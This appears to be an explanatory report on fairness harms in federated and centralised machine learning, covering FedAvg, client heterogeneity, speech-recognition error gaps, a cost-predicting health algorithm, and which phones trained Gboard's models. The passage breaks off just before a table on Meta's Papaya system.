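# Quality-of-service, allocative and representational harms in centralised and federated machine learning

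## Three kinds of harm and how federated learning works

A machine-learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such systems can treat some social groups worse than others, and researchers classify the resulting harms by type. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. An allocative harm occurs when a system's decisions withhold money, opportunities or services from some groups. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group, whether or not anyone loses a resource.

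Researchers have mostly studied these harms in systems built with centralised (or pooled-data) training, the usual method, in which developers gather all the training data in one place. In federated learning, many phones, or a handful of hospitals or banks, train one shared model. A server coordinates the training, but the company that runs it does not collect their raw data in readable form.

Federated learning is meant to protect privacy, but it also changes who influences the model and what its developer can find out about the people who use it. This raises two questions about any federated system that seems to serve minorities badly. The first is at what stage of development those people were left out. The second is whether the evidence shows that people were harmed, or only that the model performed worse on some phones or at some hospitals than others.

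### The harms

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) sorted the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, into five types. They define a harm as an "adverse lived experience" that results from a system operating in the world. A gap in error rates is therefore a sign that some people may be worse off, but further evidence is needed to show that they are.

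Voice assistants can cause quality-of-service harm in everyday use. Speakers whose dialect the software handles badly told researchers that they change how they talk to get a usable answer. Shelby and colleagues count this extra effort as a harm, along with the lost benefit of a product that works poorly and the feeling that it was made for someone else. They attribute these harms to developers tuning systems for the users they imagine.

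Housing advertisements targeted by race or ethnicity can cause allocative harm by giving some people fewer homes to choose from. People excluded by the targeting never see the listings, so they have little chance of noticing the loss. Shelby and colleagues call this opportunity loss and distinguish it from direct economic loss, as when a shop's pricing software shows some customers higher prices for the same goods.

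Representational harm can occur without anyone losing a home or money. In the literature Shelby and colleagues reviewed, a woman planning her wedding to another woman searched for "lesbian wedding" and kept getting pictures of straight couples. They classify this as erasure. Their other categories are stereotyping, demeaning and alienating social groups, denying people the chance to say who they are, and treating social categories as natural facts.

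These kinds of harm can overlap. A speech recogniser that garbles some accents does quality-of-service harm, and if an employer uses it to screen video applications, those speakers can also lose out on jobs, which is an allocative harm. Shelby and colleagues list alienation both as a representational harm and as a result of poor service. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software package for measuring such disparities, also notes that several harms can fall on one group. It adds that the package suits allocative and quality-of-service harms best because they are the easiest to measure. If a toolkit of this kind finds no disparities, that is therefore little evidence that a system avoids stereotyping or erasure.

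*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) traces the distinction between allocative and representational harm to work by Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy also includes interpersonal and societal harms. Interpersonal harms damage relations between people or a person's sense of control, and include stalking through a connected car and privacy violations. Societal harms build up across whole populations, and range from misinformation to the environmental damage from running the machines. Privacy violations, which federated learning is meant to prevent, therefore belong to a different category from the three harms discussed here, and a system can do well on privacy but badly on those three.

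### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. Text typed on a phone is well suited to training a model that predicts the next word, because each word typed is the correct answer to the prediction before it, and because people write chat messages very differently from Wikipedia articles. But the text also contains passwords and private messages, so McMahan and colleagues left it on the phones and did the training there. They called each participating device a client.

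Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some clients from those that qualify at that moment. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered wi-fi connection, so that its owner notices nothing.
2. The selected clients download the current model and a small training program.
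3. Each client trains its copy on its own examples, usually by stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that nudges the model's internal numbers (its parameters) in whatever direction reduces its errors.
4. The server collects a combination of the clients' updates. It may drop clients that are slow to report, and engineers can add encryption or random noise at this point to protect privacy.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

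For a model trained on phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. In total, 100,000 to 10 million devices contribute, from a population of 1 million to 10 billion. A phone can therefore belong to a federation for a long time without its data being used to train a particular model.

The standard way to combine the updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. In its basic form the new shared model is

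w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

where wₖ is the model that client k arrives at, nₖ is the number of examples client k trained on, and n is the total number of examples across the clients in the round. Suppose three clients hold 900, 90 and 10 examples. Then n is 1,000 and their weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

Suppose training takes a parameter to 2 on both larger clients and to 10 on the smallest, which has a weight of 0.01 and data unlike the others'. The weighted average is 0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 10, or 2.08. The smallest client's value is eight units above the others', but it raises the average by only 0.08. Equal weights would have given about 4.67.

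Pooling the data has the same effect, so this is not specific to federated learning. If every client takes part and each takes a single step using all its data, FedAvg's result is identical to the step a developer would take with all 1,000 examples pooled. Ten unusual examples in a thousand have little influence either way. To speed up training, McMahan and colleagues let each client take many steps before reporting, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. This departs from the pooled calculation because each copy drifts towards its own client's data before the averaging, and that data may look nothing like the population's.

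A minority whose members each type very little can still carry weight in training if there are enough of them and their phones take part. Ninety phones with 10 examples each, for instance, hold 900 examples in total. But when one clinic holds nearly all the records of a community, the community's weight is close to that clinic's weight.

### Phones and institutions

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device from cross-silo federated learning. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other devices, possibly billions of them. Only a fraction are available at any time, the server cannot contact a particular client, and each client will probably contribute to a given model at most once. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the participating clients to drop out during a round. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically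 between 2 and 100 of them. They are almost always available, the server can contact each one individually, and all of them can take part in every round.

Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi note in *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), a critical review of 121 papers, that a phone's user both supplies the data and receives the model's predictions. A hospital or bank instead supplies data about its patients or customers and uses the model to make decisions about them. If an error in a bank's model leads to a refused loan, the harm falls on the applicant, who is not a party to the federation.

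Both descriptions of a round assume that training happens where the data are, but this is no longer always true for phones. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, reported that cross-device systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, far smaller than current language models, because phones lack the memory and computing power for more. They proposed defining federated learning by its privacy guarantees and dropping the requirement that data stay on the device. Google has since built such a system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones encrypt their training examples and upload them. The decryption keys go only to programs named in a published policy, which run inside server hardware that hides its contents even from the operator. Google already trains models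 for Gboard, its Android keyboard, this way and reports faster training and better accuracy.

This removes some obstacles for slow phones, since training no longer waits for them to finish a computation. Google's engineers still see only what the published program releases, not the examples behind it. A program could in principle measure how well the model serves different groups, but only if the uploads recorded who belonged to which group.

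### The stages of building a federated model

Taik and colleagues divide the work into seven stages, and argue that a population can drop out at any of them:

1. Problem formulation: the developer decides what the model should predict and what counts as success. A health model that assumes one pattern of disease everywhere will fail in regions with another.
2. Model initialisation: the developer chooses the model's size and starting point. A model too large for older phones excludes their owners before training starts.
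3. Client selection: the server picks who trains in each round.
4. Local training: the clients fit the model to their own data, which the developer cannot inspect or correct.
5. Aggregation: the server combines the updates, and decides how long to wait and how much each one counts.
6. Evaluation: the developer measures the result, often as an average that can hide a bad outcome for a few.
7. Deployment and incentives: the model goes into use, and in some federations the clients receive rewards according to what they contributed.

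Developers often add privacy mechanisms and defences against sabotage on top of these stages. Taik and colleagues count these additions as possible sources of harm too, so they add privacy and reputational harms to the list.

The stages do not clearly show one way that people are excluded. In *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, a survey of remedies, Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) point out that selection happens twice. Someone first decides which pool of clients training could ever reach, and the server then draws from that pool in each round. Fixing the draw does not help people outside the pool. Avent and colleagues give the example of people who cannot afford the device, who are missing from both the training data and the evaluation that might have revealed their absence.

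### Unequal clients and an operator who cannot see them

Clients in a federation are unequal, which the literature calls heterogeneity. They differ in the size and kind of their data, in their computers and connections, and in the laws and institutions they work under. *Unraveling the Interconnected Axes of Heterogeneity in Machine Learning* (Molamohammadi, Le Roux and colleagues, 2023) sorts these differences into data, resources, and a third axis of values, culture and regulation. Its main criticism is that researchers treat the axes one at a time, when in practice they occur together. A small rural clinic is likely to have few records, few of them digitised, and nobody on staff to run the software. A method that corrects for the few records may still require a fast computer.

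The server's operator also cannot see who is behind the clients. On phones this is deliberate. Contributions are anonymous and short-lived, and the operator sees them only in combination, so it usually cannot check whether late updates came from poorer users. Race and gender are rarely recorded. Avent and colleagues add that one phone does not always mean one person, particularly outside Western countries, where several people may share a handset. When the clients are hospitals, the coordinator knows which hospital sent an update, but the patients' characteristics stay in that hospital's files.

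Unequal clients and an operator that cannot see them are a worse problem together than either is alone. If all clients were alike, it would hardly matter which of them the operator could see. An operator that could see every client could count the missing people and give more weight to those who remain, even if the clients were unequal.

Avent and colleagues argue, however, that federation can bring in people whom a single institution's dataset would have missed. Privacy law in the United States restricts the sharing of patients' and students' records, so developers often train on data from one institution, whose patients or students may be mostly of one ethnicity or income level. Whether a federated model is fairer depends on the model it is compared with, and one trained only on data from a wealthy teaching hospital is easy to improve on.

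### From social group to client

Shelby and colleagues define quality-of-service harm as a system performing worse for some social groups than for others, along lines such as disability, ethnicity, gender identity or race. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* also compares groups. Taik and colleagues instead use the term for a federated model that performs unequally across clients.

This usage has a history of its own. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, took their idea of fairness from wireless networks, where an operator who maximises total traffic may leave some users with a poor connection. They treated the shared model as the thing to be shared out and looked for more uniform accuracy across devices. Ordinary training minimises the weighted sum of the clients' losses, a loss being a measure of how wrong the model is on a client's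 data. Li and colleagues raise each loss to the power q + 1 first:

minimise Σₖ pₖ Fₖ^(q+1) / (q + 1)

Here Fₖ is client k's loss and pₖ its ordinary weight. The method multiplies each client's influence on the model by its loss raised to the power q. When q is 0 nothing changes, and when q is 1 a client with double the loss has twice the influence. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the variance of accuracy across devices fell by 45% on average with no loss of average accuracy. They distinguished this aim from protecting a social attribute, since devices may not divide along such lines.

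Later papers define fairness more loosely. Mukhtiar and colleagues define group fairness as equity among "demographic groups of clients", which makes sense when a client is one person's phone but makes little sense when it is a hospital. They also describe "good-intent fairness", an idea from Mohri and colleagues, as reducing the worst loss among protected groups. Li and colleagues, drawing on the same source, describe it as keeping the model from improving its fit to one device by worsening its fit to another.

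A hospital example shows why the difference matters. The client gap is the difference in a model's performance between hospitals, and the group gap is the difference between social groups. In this example, which uses invented figures, two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and we know whether a diagnostic model is correct for each patient.

| Situation | Client gap | Group gap within each hospital | Group gap over all patients |
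|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital has 900 majority and 100 minority patients. The model is right for 92% of majority and 72% of minority patients in both. | 0 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| The hospitals have the same mix as above. The model is right for 95% of everyone at hospital A and 85% of everyone at hospital B, which has an older scanner. | 10 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| The accuracies are 95% and 85% again, but 900 of A's patients belong to the majority and 900 of B's to the minority. | 10 points | 0 points | 8 points |

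In the case with equal scores, both hospitals report 90% accuracy, but the model fails minority patients more than three times as often as other patients. A coordinator who receives only one accuracy figure from each hospital would not see this disparity. A method that evens out accuracy between clients would not reduce it, because their accuracies are already equal.

With the older scanner and identical patient mixes, the gap between hospitals leaves hospital B's patients worse off, but not as members of a social group, so it is not a quality-of-service harm under Shelby and colleagues' definition. If the minority patients were moved to hospital B, the gap would become one, even though the model's performance at each site would stay the same. Each hospital would still find no gap when comparing groups among its own patients. *FedFACT* (2025) captures this distinction by defining local fairness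 in terms of the group gap within each client's data and global fairness in terms of the group gap across the whole federation.

Taik and colleagues warn that a "client" may be an entire hospital while the consequences fall on its patients, but their definition of quality-of-service harm fits poorly with that warning. Gaps between clients are still useful to know about, especially where different hospitals serve different communities, because they help investigators decide where to look. Finding out whether a social group is worse off requires comparing outcomes by group across all the sites. Hospitals that record their patients' ethnicity could do this together, but for phones such records often do not exist.

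## The three harms in models trained on pooled data

A developer who holds all the training data in one place can compare a model's results across social groups and look for the cause of any gap. Researchers have documented poor service in speech recognition and unfair allocation of care in American hospitals, with figures for each group. There is less evidence on representational harm, partly because researchers disagree about how to measure it.

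*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides ordinary development into six stages: problem formulation, dataset, model design, training, evaluation, and use and monitoring. At the dataset stage, developers collect, clean and label examples. Taik and colleagues' seven stages of federated development include no equivalent. Federated developers cannot see the data, so they cannot clean or label it. The closest they can come is choosing which clients take part.

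### Speech recognisers and Black speakers

In 2020 the speech-to-text services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft all made nearly twice as many mistakes with Black speakers as with white speakers. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, using interviews that experts had transcribed by hand. The 73 Black speakers came from Washington DC, Rochester in New York State, and Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The 42 white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets and matched the two groups' snippets by length and by the speaker's age and gender. This left 2,141 snippets from each group, with 19.8 hours of audio in total.

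They scored each service by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person spoke. Two wrong words and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give a rate of 0.30.

The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Black men had the highest average, at 0.41. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, with error rates of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 0.45 and 0.23. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 is unusable, the software produced unusable transcripts for 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers'.

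To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues considered the two main parts of a recogniser: the acoustic model, which interprets the sounds, and the language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Vocabulary was not the problem, since 98 to 99% of the words that either group used appeared somewhere in each service's transcripts. The companies' language models were not available, so the researchers tested three public ones. On average, these predicted the Black speakers' words better, although they handled the omission of the verb "be", a feature of African American Vernacular English, poorly.

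Koenecke and colleagues then compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words. Error rates were still 1.5 to 2.3 times as high for the Black speakers, depending on the service. Since the words were the same, the difference had to come from pronunciation, rhythm or the recordings. The researchers concluded that the companies had probably trained their acoustic models on too little speech from Black people, which would mean the harm began at the dataset stage.

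This remains an inference, because the researchers could see only the systems' transcripts. The companies could have checked it by listening to their training audio, even without a record of each speaker's race. A linguist working with the researchers counted features of African American Vernacular English per word in 150 snippets. The count was highest in Princeville, lower in Washington and lowest in Rochester, and the error rates followed the same order. A company with its recordings in one place could do the same count, find which kinds of speech were scarce, record more of them and test again.

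The Rochester speakers' median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 of white speakers in Sacramento, so the errors seem to have depended more on dialect than on race itself. A weakness of the study is that all the white speakers were Californian and all the Black speakers lived in the east. The Princeville interviews were also recorded on cassette, in 2004. Koenecke and colleagues answered that the two Californian sites gave similar results despite being very different places, and that errors rose with the use of dialect. They still asked for a comparison within one region.

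*I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) examines how errors in voice technology affect African American users, which error rates do not show. The users had trouble getting the software to recognise what they wanted, and the failures left them feeling othered. Together with the error rates, this is good evidence of a quality-of-service harm.

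The companies have since replaced the 2020 systems, and newer recognisers make far fewer mistakes overall. Some of them use a large language model to turn sound into text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine recognisers on Fair-Speech, a set of mobile recordings, and found that Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine. The gap between Black and white speakers was statistically significant for all but OpenAI's Whisper large-v3.

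| System | Recordings | Error rate, Black speakers | Error rate, white speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five commercial services, 2020 | Interviews | 35% | 19% | 1.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Fair-Speech | 10.25% | 9.42% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fair-Speech | 8.45% | 2.79% | 3.0 |

Qwen3-1.7B, which uses a language model, made the fewest errors for Black speakers, but it made errors three times as often for them as for white speakers. Someone dictating a letter would care more about the absolute error rate, which determines how much they have to correct, so Black users are better off with Qwen than with Whisper for that purpose. The ratio between the groups' error rates matters more when an employer uses transcripts to compare job candidates. Whisper's error rates for Black and white speakers were nearly equal, but it served speakers with accents worse than before because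 it more often invented text that nobody had spoken.

The two sets of recordings are too different to measure progress since 2020. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) suggests that ordinary conversation is harder to transcribe. The best of five small or older systems got 28.5% of words wrong in conversational African American English, and all five had much higher error rates than on their own benchmarks.

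A low average error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked linguistically diverse Americans to say US street names, and 15 speech recognition models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft had an average error rate of 44%. A navigation app that gets the street name wrong isn't useful, even if it transcribes every other word correctly.

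The five firms had the data but did not report the problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with company disclosures, lists the 2020 disparity among the risks that the firms disclosed neither before nor after the incident.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such product at a large academic hospital. They do not name the seller, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, citing the Wall Street Journal, identifies it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

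The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues had scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker, on average, to get the same score.

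This happened because the software's developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical spending, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. That is true on average, but Black patients in the study cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to the barriers poorer patients face in getting to a doctor, mistrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. The software never received a patient's race as an input, but the spending figures it learned to predict already included this difference.

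A common test for bias would have missed this. A score R is calibrated across groups for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Under this criterion, Black and white patients with the same score have, on average, the same outcome, Y. The software came close to meeting it when Y was spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The software failed badly when Y was the number of chronic conditions. An auditor who accepted spending, the developer's choice of outcome, would have reported no problem.

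Counting the patients selected would not have revealed it either. Black people made up 17.7% of those whom the software automatically identified for the programme and only about 12% of the patients in the study, so they looked over-represented. Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate what the share would be if selection followed illness. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%, which is an estimate of the disparity and not a count of patients turned away.

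The researchers then trained three models of their own using the same kind of data and the same method, changing only the target. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs these patients account for | Share of all active chronic conditions they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
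| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital or insurer that runs the programme partly to save money. Predicting cost was defensible and standard across the industry, but deciding what the programme was for greatly affected who got into it.

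Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients. It found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then kept the software's inputs and training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

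Doctors had the final say on most patients but did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from the same risk bands would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health from the same bands would have given 26.9%.

The harm arose at problem formulation, so it needs a different remedy from the one for speech recognition. More recordings of Black speakers would probably help a recogniser, but more records of Black patients would have left this software just as unfair, because it would only have become better at predicting their low spending. The evidence of allocative harm in selection is strong, since sicker people were less likely to be offered a place. Obermeyer and colleagues did not track the health of patients who missed out, and relied on other research that found such programmes effective.

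### Photographs and captions

In 2015 Google's photo-sorting app labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised, and its developers said the training set had contained too few Black faces for the software to learn the difference. If they were right, the harm began at the dataset stage, as it probably did with the speech recognisers. Instead of relying on a better dataset, Google stopped the app from labelling anything as a primate, and the block was still in place in 2023. The block prevents the insult from recurring, but users cannot tell from it whether the software has become better at recognising Black people.

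The case became known because one of the people in the picture complained, so outsiders could not tell how common the error was. Measuring that takes a systematic check of a model's output. Wang, Barocas and colleagues carried out such a check in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), on software that writes a sentence describing a picture. To measure stereotyping, they compared the software's captions with captions written by people and picked out the words the software had wrongly added. They then reviewed each word by hand to decide whether it fitted a stereotype about what was in the picture or was just a mistake. To measure demeaning treatment, they checked how often the captions mentioned the people in a picture at all, since leaving them out can be dehumanising.

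Both checks require the images, and the stereotyping check also requires a reliable caption for each one. With a shared collection, researchers can commission the captions and review the same images repeatedly as they refine their definitions. If the images stay on people's phones, only the phones' owners can look at them.

Some representational harms do not depend on errors. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Stanford researchers trained to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They classify the harm as denying people the chance to say who they are, and trace it to the problem formulation stage. Making such a model more accurate would not remove the harm, because labelling someone as gay without their consent can put them in danger even if the label is right.

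### Can representational harm be measured?

Critics argue that representational harm is too vague a category to measure, and differences between classifications give them some support. Shelby and colleagues treat erasure as a separate kind of representational harm, while Smith and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of stereotyping. Two teams could therefore report different amounts of erasure and stereotyping in the same outputs.

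Measuring stereotyping also requires choosing what to compare the outputs with. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a model stereotypes a group if it predicts an outcome for the group more often than the outcome really occurs. Suppose an image generator draws 100 engineers, 85 of them men, in a hypothetical country where 85% of engineers are men. By this standard, the generator is not stereotyping. Someone who thinks the pictures should show men and women equally would find an excess of 35 men. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the pictures should show.

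Defenders of the category accept much of this criticism. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) attributes the difficulty to overly general definitions. Its example is FairPrism, a dataset of machine-written text that people have labelled for stereotyping and demeaning language. Under the paper's more detailed definitions, at least one of the FairPrism examples is unfair to an individual and does not belong with harms to social groups. The paper uses speech act theory, a philosophical theory of what people do with words, to separate what a system does in producing a sentence from the sentence's effect on readers. Annotators can then label the behaviour without guessing how readers will feel. Finding out whether it hurts anyone requires research with readers, much as Mengesha and colleagues studied users to learn how transcription errors affected them.

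*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) similarly proposes a definition of erasure with six components, which practitioners fill in for their own setting. Cultures may differ on what counts as erasing a group, so a measure designed for one setting may not work in another. The definition makes the term more precise, but scores from different settings may no longer be comparable.

Even a precise measure may not be useful. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews with practitioners about seven possible problems with the available tools, including tools that don't measure what they are meant to, give different results when used again, or produce results that no one can act on.

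The replies answer the charge of vagueness better than the charge that measurement is hard. The other two harms are also harder to measure than they look. Whether the hospital software was fair depended on whether the auditor compared costs or illnesses, and word error rate counts a wrong "the" as heavily as a wrong street name. But measures of these two harms can be checked against something independent, such as a blood test or a human transcript, which is mostly not possible for stereotyping.

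### Who could use the pooled data

Testing a model by group does not require access to its training data. Koenecke and colleagues needed only their own recordings, a known race for each speaker and a way to submit audio to the services. The same test would work on a recogniser trained by federated learning. Training data matter for explaining why a gap exists and working out how to close it. The companies could have searched their recordings for answers, but the outside researchers could not.

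Pooled data help whoever holds them, and outsiders benefit only if they are given access. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access as rare, because companies usually keep such algorithms private. They could explain the bias only because they had the software's inputs, its target and data on the patients' later health.

Those records came from one hospital, however, and a hospital in a federation would still have its own. It could link scores to illness for its own patients and discover the same problem. It would be harder to repeat what the manufacturer did, which was to confirm on a national dataset that the pattern held elsewhere and then retrain with a new target. In a federation, the hospitals would have to run that check themselves and agree on how to measure illness before they could train on it. Correcting labels is harder still when the data are on phones, because the developer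 cannot listen to the audio or read the text.

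## Which phones get to train a keyboard model

In their 2026 paper on Gboard, Daly and colleagues counted the phones that helped train a Japanese language model for the keyboard. In Google's older system, which did the training on the phones themselves, 35.5 million phones became available over 38 days, and 8.5 million of them (23.9%) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server. The remaining 6.5 million received work at least once but were always interrupted before finishing it.

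Part of the shortfall arose because training had too few places for every phone. The server ran 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, which makes 19.5 million places, enough for at most 55% of the available phones. Training reached fewer than half that many because the phones that took part did so about 2.3 times each on average.

Phones that were available more often, or at hours when few others were, were more likely to be selected. Most people charge their phones overnight, so a nurse on night shifts who charges at noon would face less competition. Someone who charges for only twenty minutes at a time might never be selected.

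With the newer system, which trains on encrypted uploads in secure server hardware, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The number of places was the same as in the older system, so each phone filled about 1.1 on average. Interruptions became rare because preparing an upload takes a phone much less work than training a model. The great majority of available phones that did not upload had no eligible data.

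Phones had to meet the same conditions to be available in both systems, yet the number of contributing phones more than doubled. Much of the earlier exclusion therefore came from the decision to compute on the phone.

Neither count is a share of Gboard's users. An "available" phone is one that is on wifi, plugged in and has enough battery, so a household that relies on mobile data may not appear among the 35.5 million. Dividing 17.8 million by 35.5 million would not give the new system's coverage either, because one count built up over six days and the other over 38. The short window also makes it harder to include rarely available phones. Uploads that arrive after training starts do not count, and the decryption keys expire, so engineers who wait longer for these phones have less time to train.

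Daly and colleagues do not break these figures down by age, income, region or phone model, so nobody can tell from them whether the 27 million phones that contributed nothing belonged to different kinds of people than the 8.5 million that contributed.

There is little evidence on whether any of this affects people's typing. Google tested an English model from the new system on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. Typing speed and the rate at which people corrected the keyboard's suggestions were about the same as with the existing model. If the old system's narrow participation had badly hurt the typical user, some improvement might have appeared. But the test compared averages, it used a different language from the one with the coverage figures, and the new model also met a privacy limit three times as strict. An improvement for a small group could easily have gone unnoticed.

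### The rules for joining

Researchers use "enrolment" for whether training could ever reach a phone, and "participation" for whether an enrolled phone contributes to a given round.

Google's early papers list the conditions a phone had to meet. To help train the model in *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), which improved Gboard's search suggestions, a phone needed at least 2 gigabytes of memory and a sufficiently recent version of Android. It also had to meet the usual conditions of being idle, charging and on wifi. The memory and software requirements shut a phone out permanently. The others shut it out only until its owner plugged it in at home, which in practice mostly happened overnight.

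Google also wanted users of American and Canadian English, so it admitted phones set to those languages. But phones in India and several other countries commonly come set to American English, and many of the phones that trained the model turned out to be in those countries. Google's engineers fixed this in later versions of the system. Including these phones could have made the model work less well for its intended users. It might equally have made the keyboard better for Indian users of English, if they received the same model.

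*Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019), on finding new words that people type, describes the same 2-gigabyte rule for keyboards in American English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indonesian. Google trained a separate model for each language on phones in that language's region. The same threshold can exclude very different shares of the population in different countries, depending on what phones people can afford, but the paper does not report these shares. These rules are seven or eight years old and may have changed.

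Some Gboard users opt out of training, while others have no choice because their phones are too old. In either case, if the people left out share a way of writing, the model learns less of it.

### Ordinary use keeps phones out

A phone can meet every permanent condition and still rarely train. *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens, using records from 136,000 phones with a keyboard app used mainly in Southeast Asia and Latin America. For a week starting on 31 January 2020, the app logged every change in charging, battery level, screen lock and network.

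The researchers then simulated federated training on four datasets, two of images and two of text. Each simulated phone held part of one dataset and could train only at times when a corresponding real phone had been idle, charging and on wifi. For comparison, they ran the same training with identical phones that were always available.

With real timetables, more than 30% of phones had never taken part by the time the model reached its target accuracy, which took 6 to 24 hours. The most active 30% did 81% of the computation. Some inequality is normal, since the most active 30% did 54% even in the ideal setting.

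Owners' habits accounted for most of the uneven participation. When Yang and colleagues gave every phone the same hardware but kept the real times when each was available, participation was about as uneven as before. Hardware differences had more effect on whether phones failed after being selected, because slow phones missed the deadline. Even with the deadline that made training fastest, an average of 11.6% of selected phones failed to report. When an interruption caused the failure, the owner had picked up the phone in 46% of cases, unplugged it in 37% and changed network in 18%.

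Their experiments also tested the method of Li and colleagues described earlier, which gives more influence to phones on which the model does badly. With ideal phones, it cut the variance in accuracy across devices by 26.3% on an image task and 10.5% on keyboard text. With realistic phones, the cuts shrank to 21.7% and 3.7%, probably because the method can't raise the weight of a phone that never reports its loss.

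Yang and colleagues assigned the timetables to the data at random, so a simulated phone's data had no connection with the habits of the person whose timetable it followed. The study therefore cannot show whose data goes missing. For the keyboard text, which came from users of the same app, the researchers also tried matching each user's text to that user's own timetable, and accuracy hardly changed. That is mild evidence that people whose phones rarely qualify do not type very differently from everyone else, at least in that app and that week. Still, a small group with its own slang could get a worse model without average accuracy changing much.

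Abdelmoniem, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, used the same simulator and timetables to run about 1,500 configurations. Like Yang and colleagues, they found that owners' behaviour does more than hardware to make a model's accuracy uneven across phones. But they found that hardware usually reduced average accuracy more than behaviour did, whereas Yang and colleagues had found the opposite. In Yang and colleagues' tests on keyboard text, real timetables reduced accuracy by 9.5% and mixed hardware by only 0.4%. The disagreement may be due to deadlines, because Abdelmoniem and colleagues looked for the shortest deadline that enough phones could meet, which would be hardest on slow phones.

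### Rules that favour fast phones

A server that waits for its slowest phone holds up all the others. A common solution is over-selection, in which the server asks for about 30% more phones than it needs and discards the last updates to arrive. *Papaya* (2021), a paper on Meta's federated system, tested this while training a language model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones.

The model's score is its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The table gives the scores after a million phone updates. Its middle column covers phones at the 99th percentile for amount of data, whose owners type a great deal.

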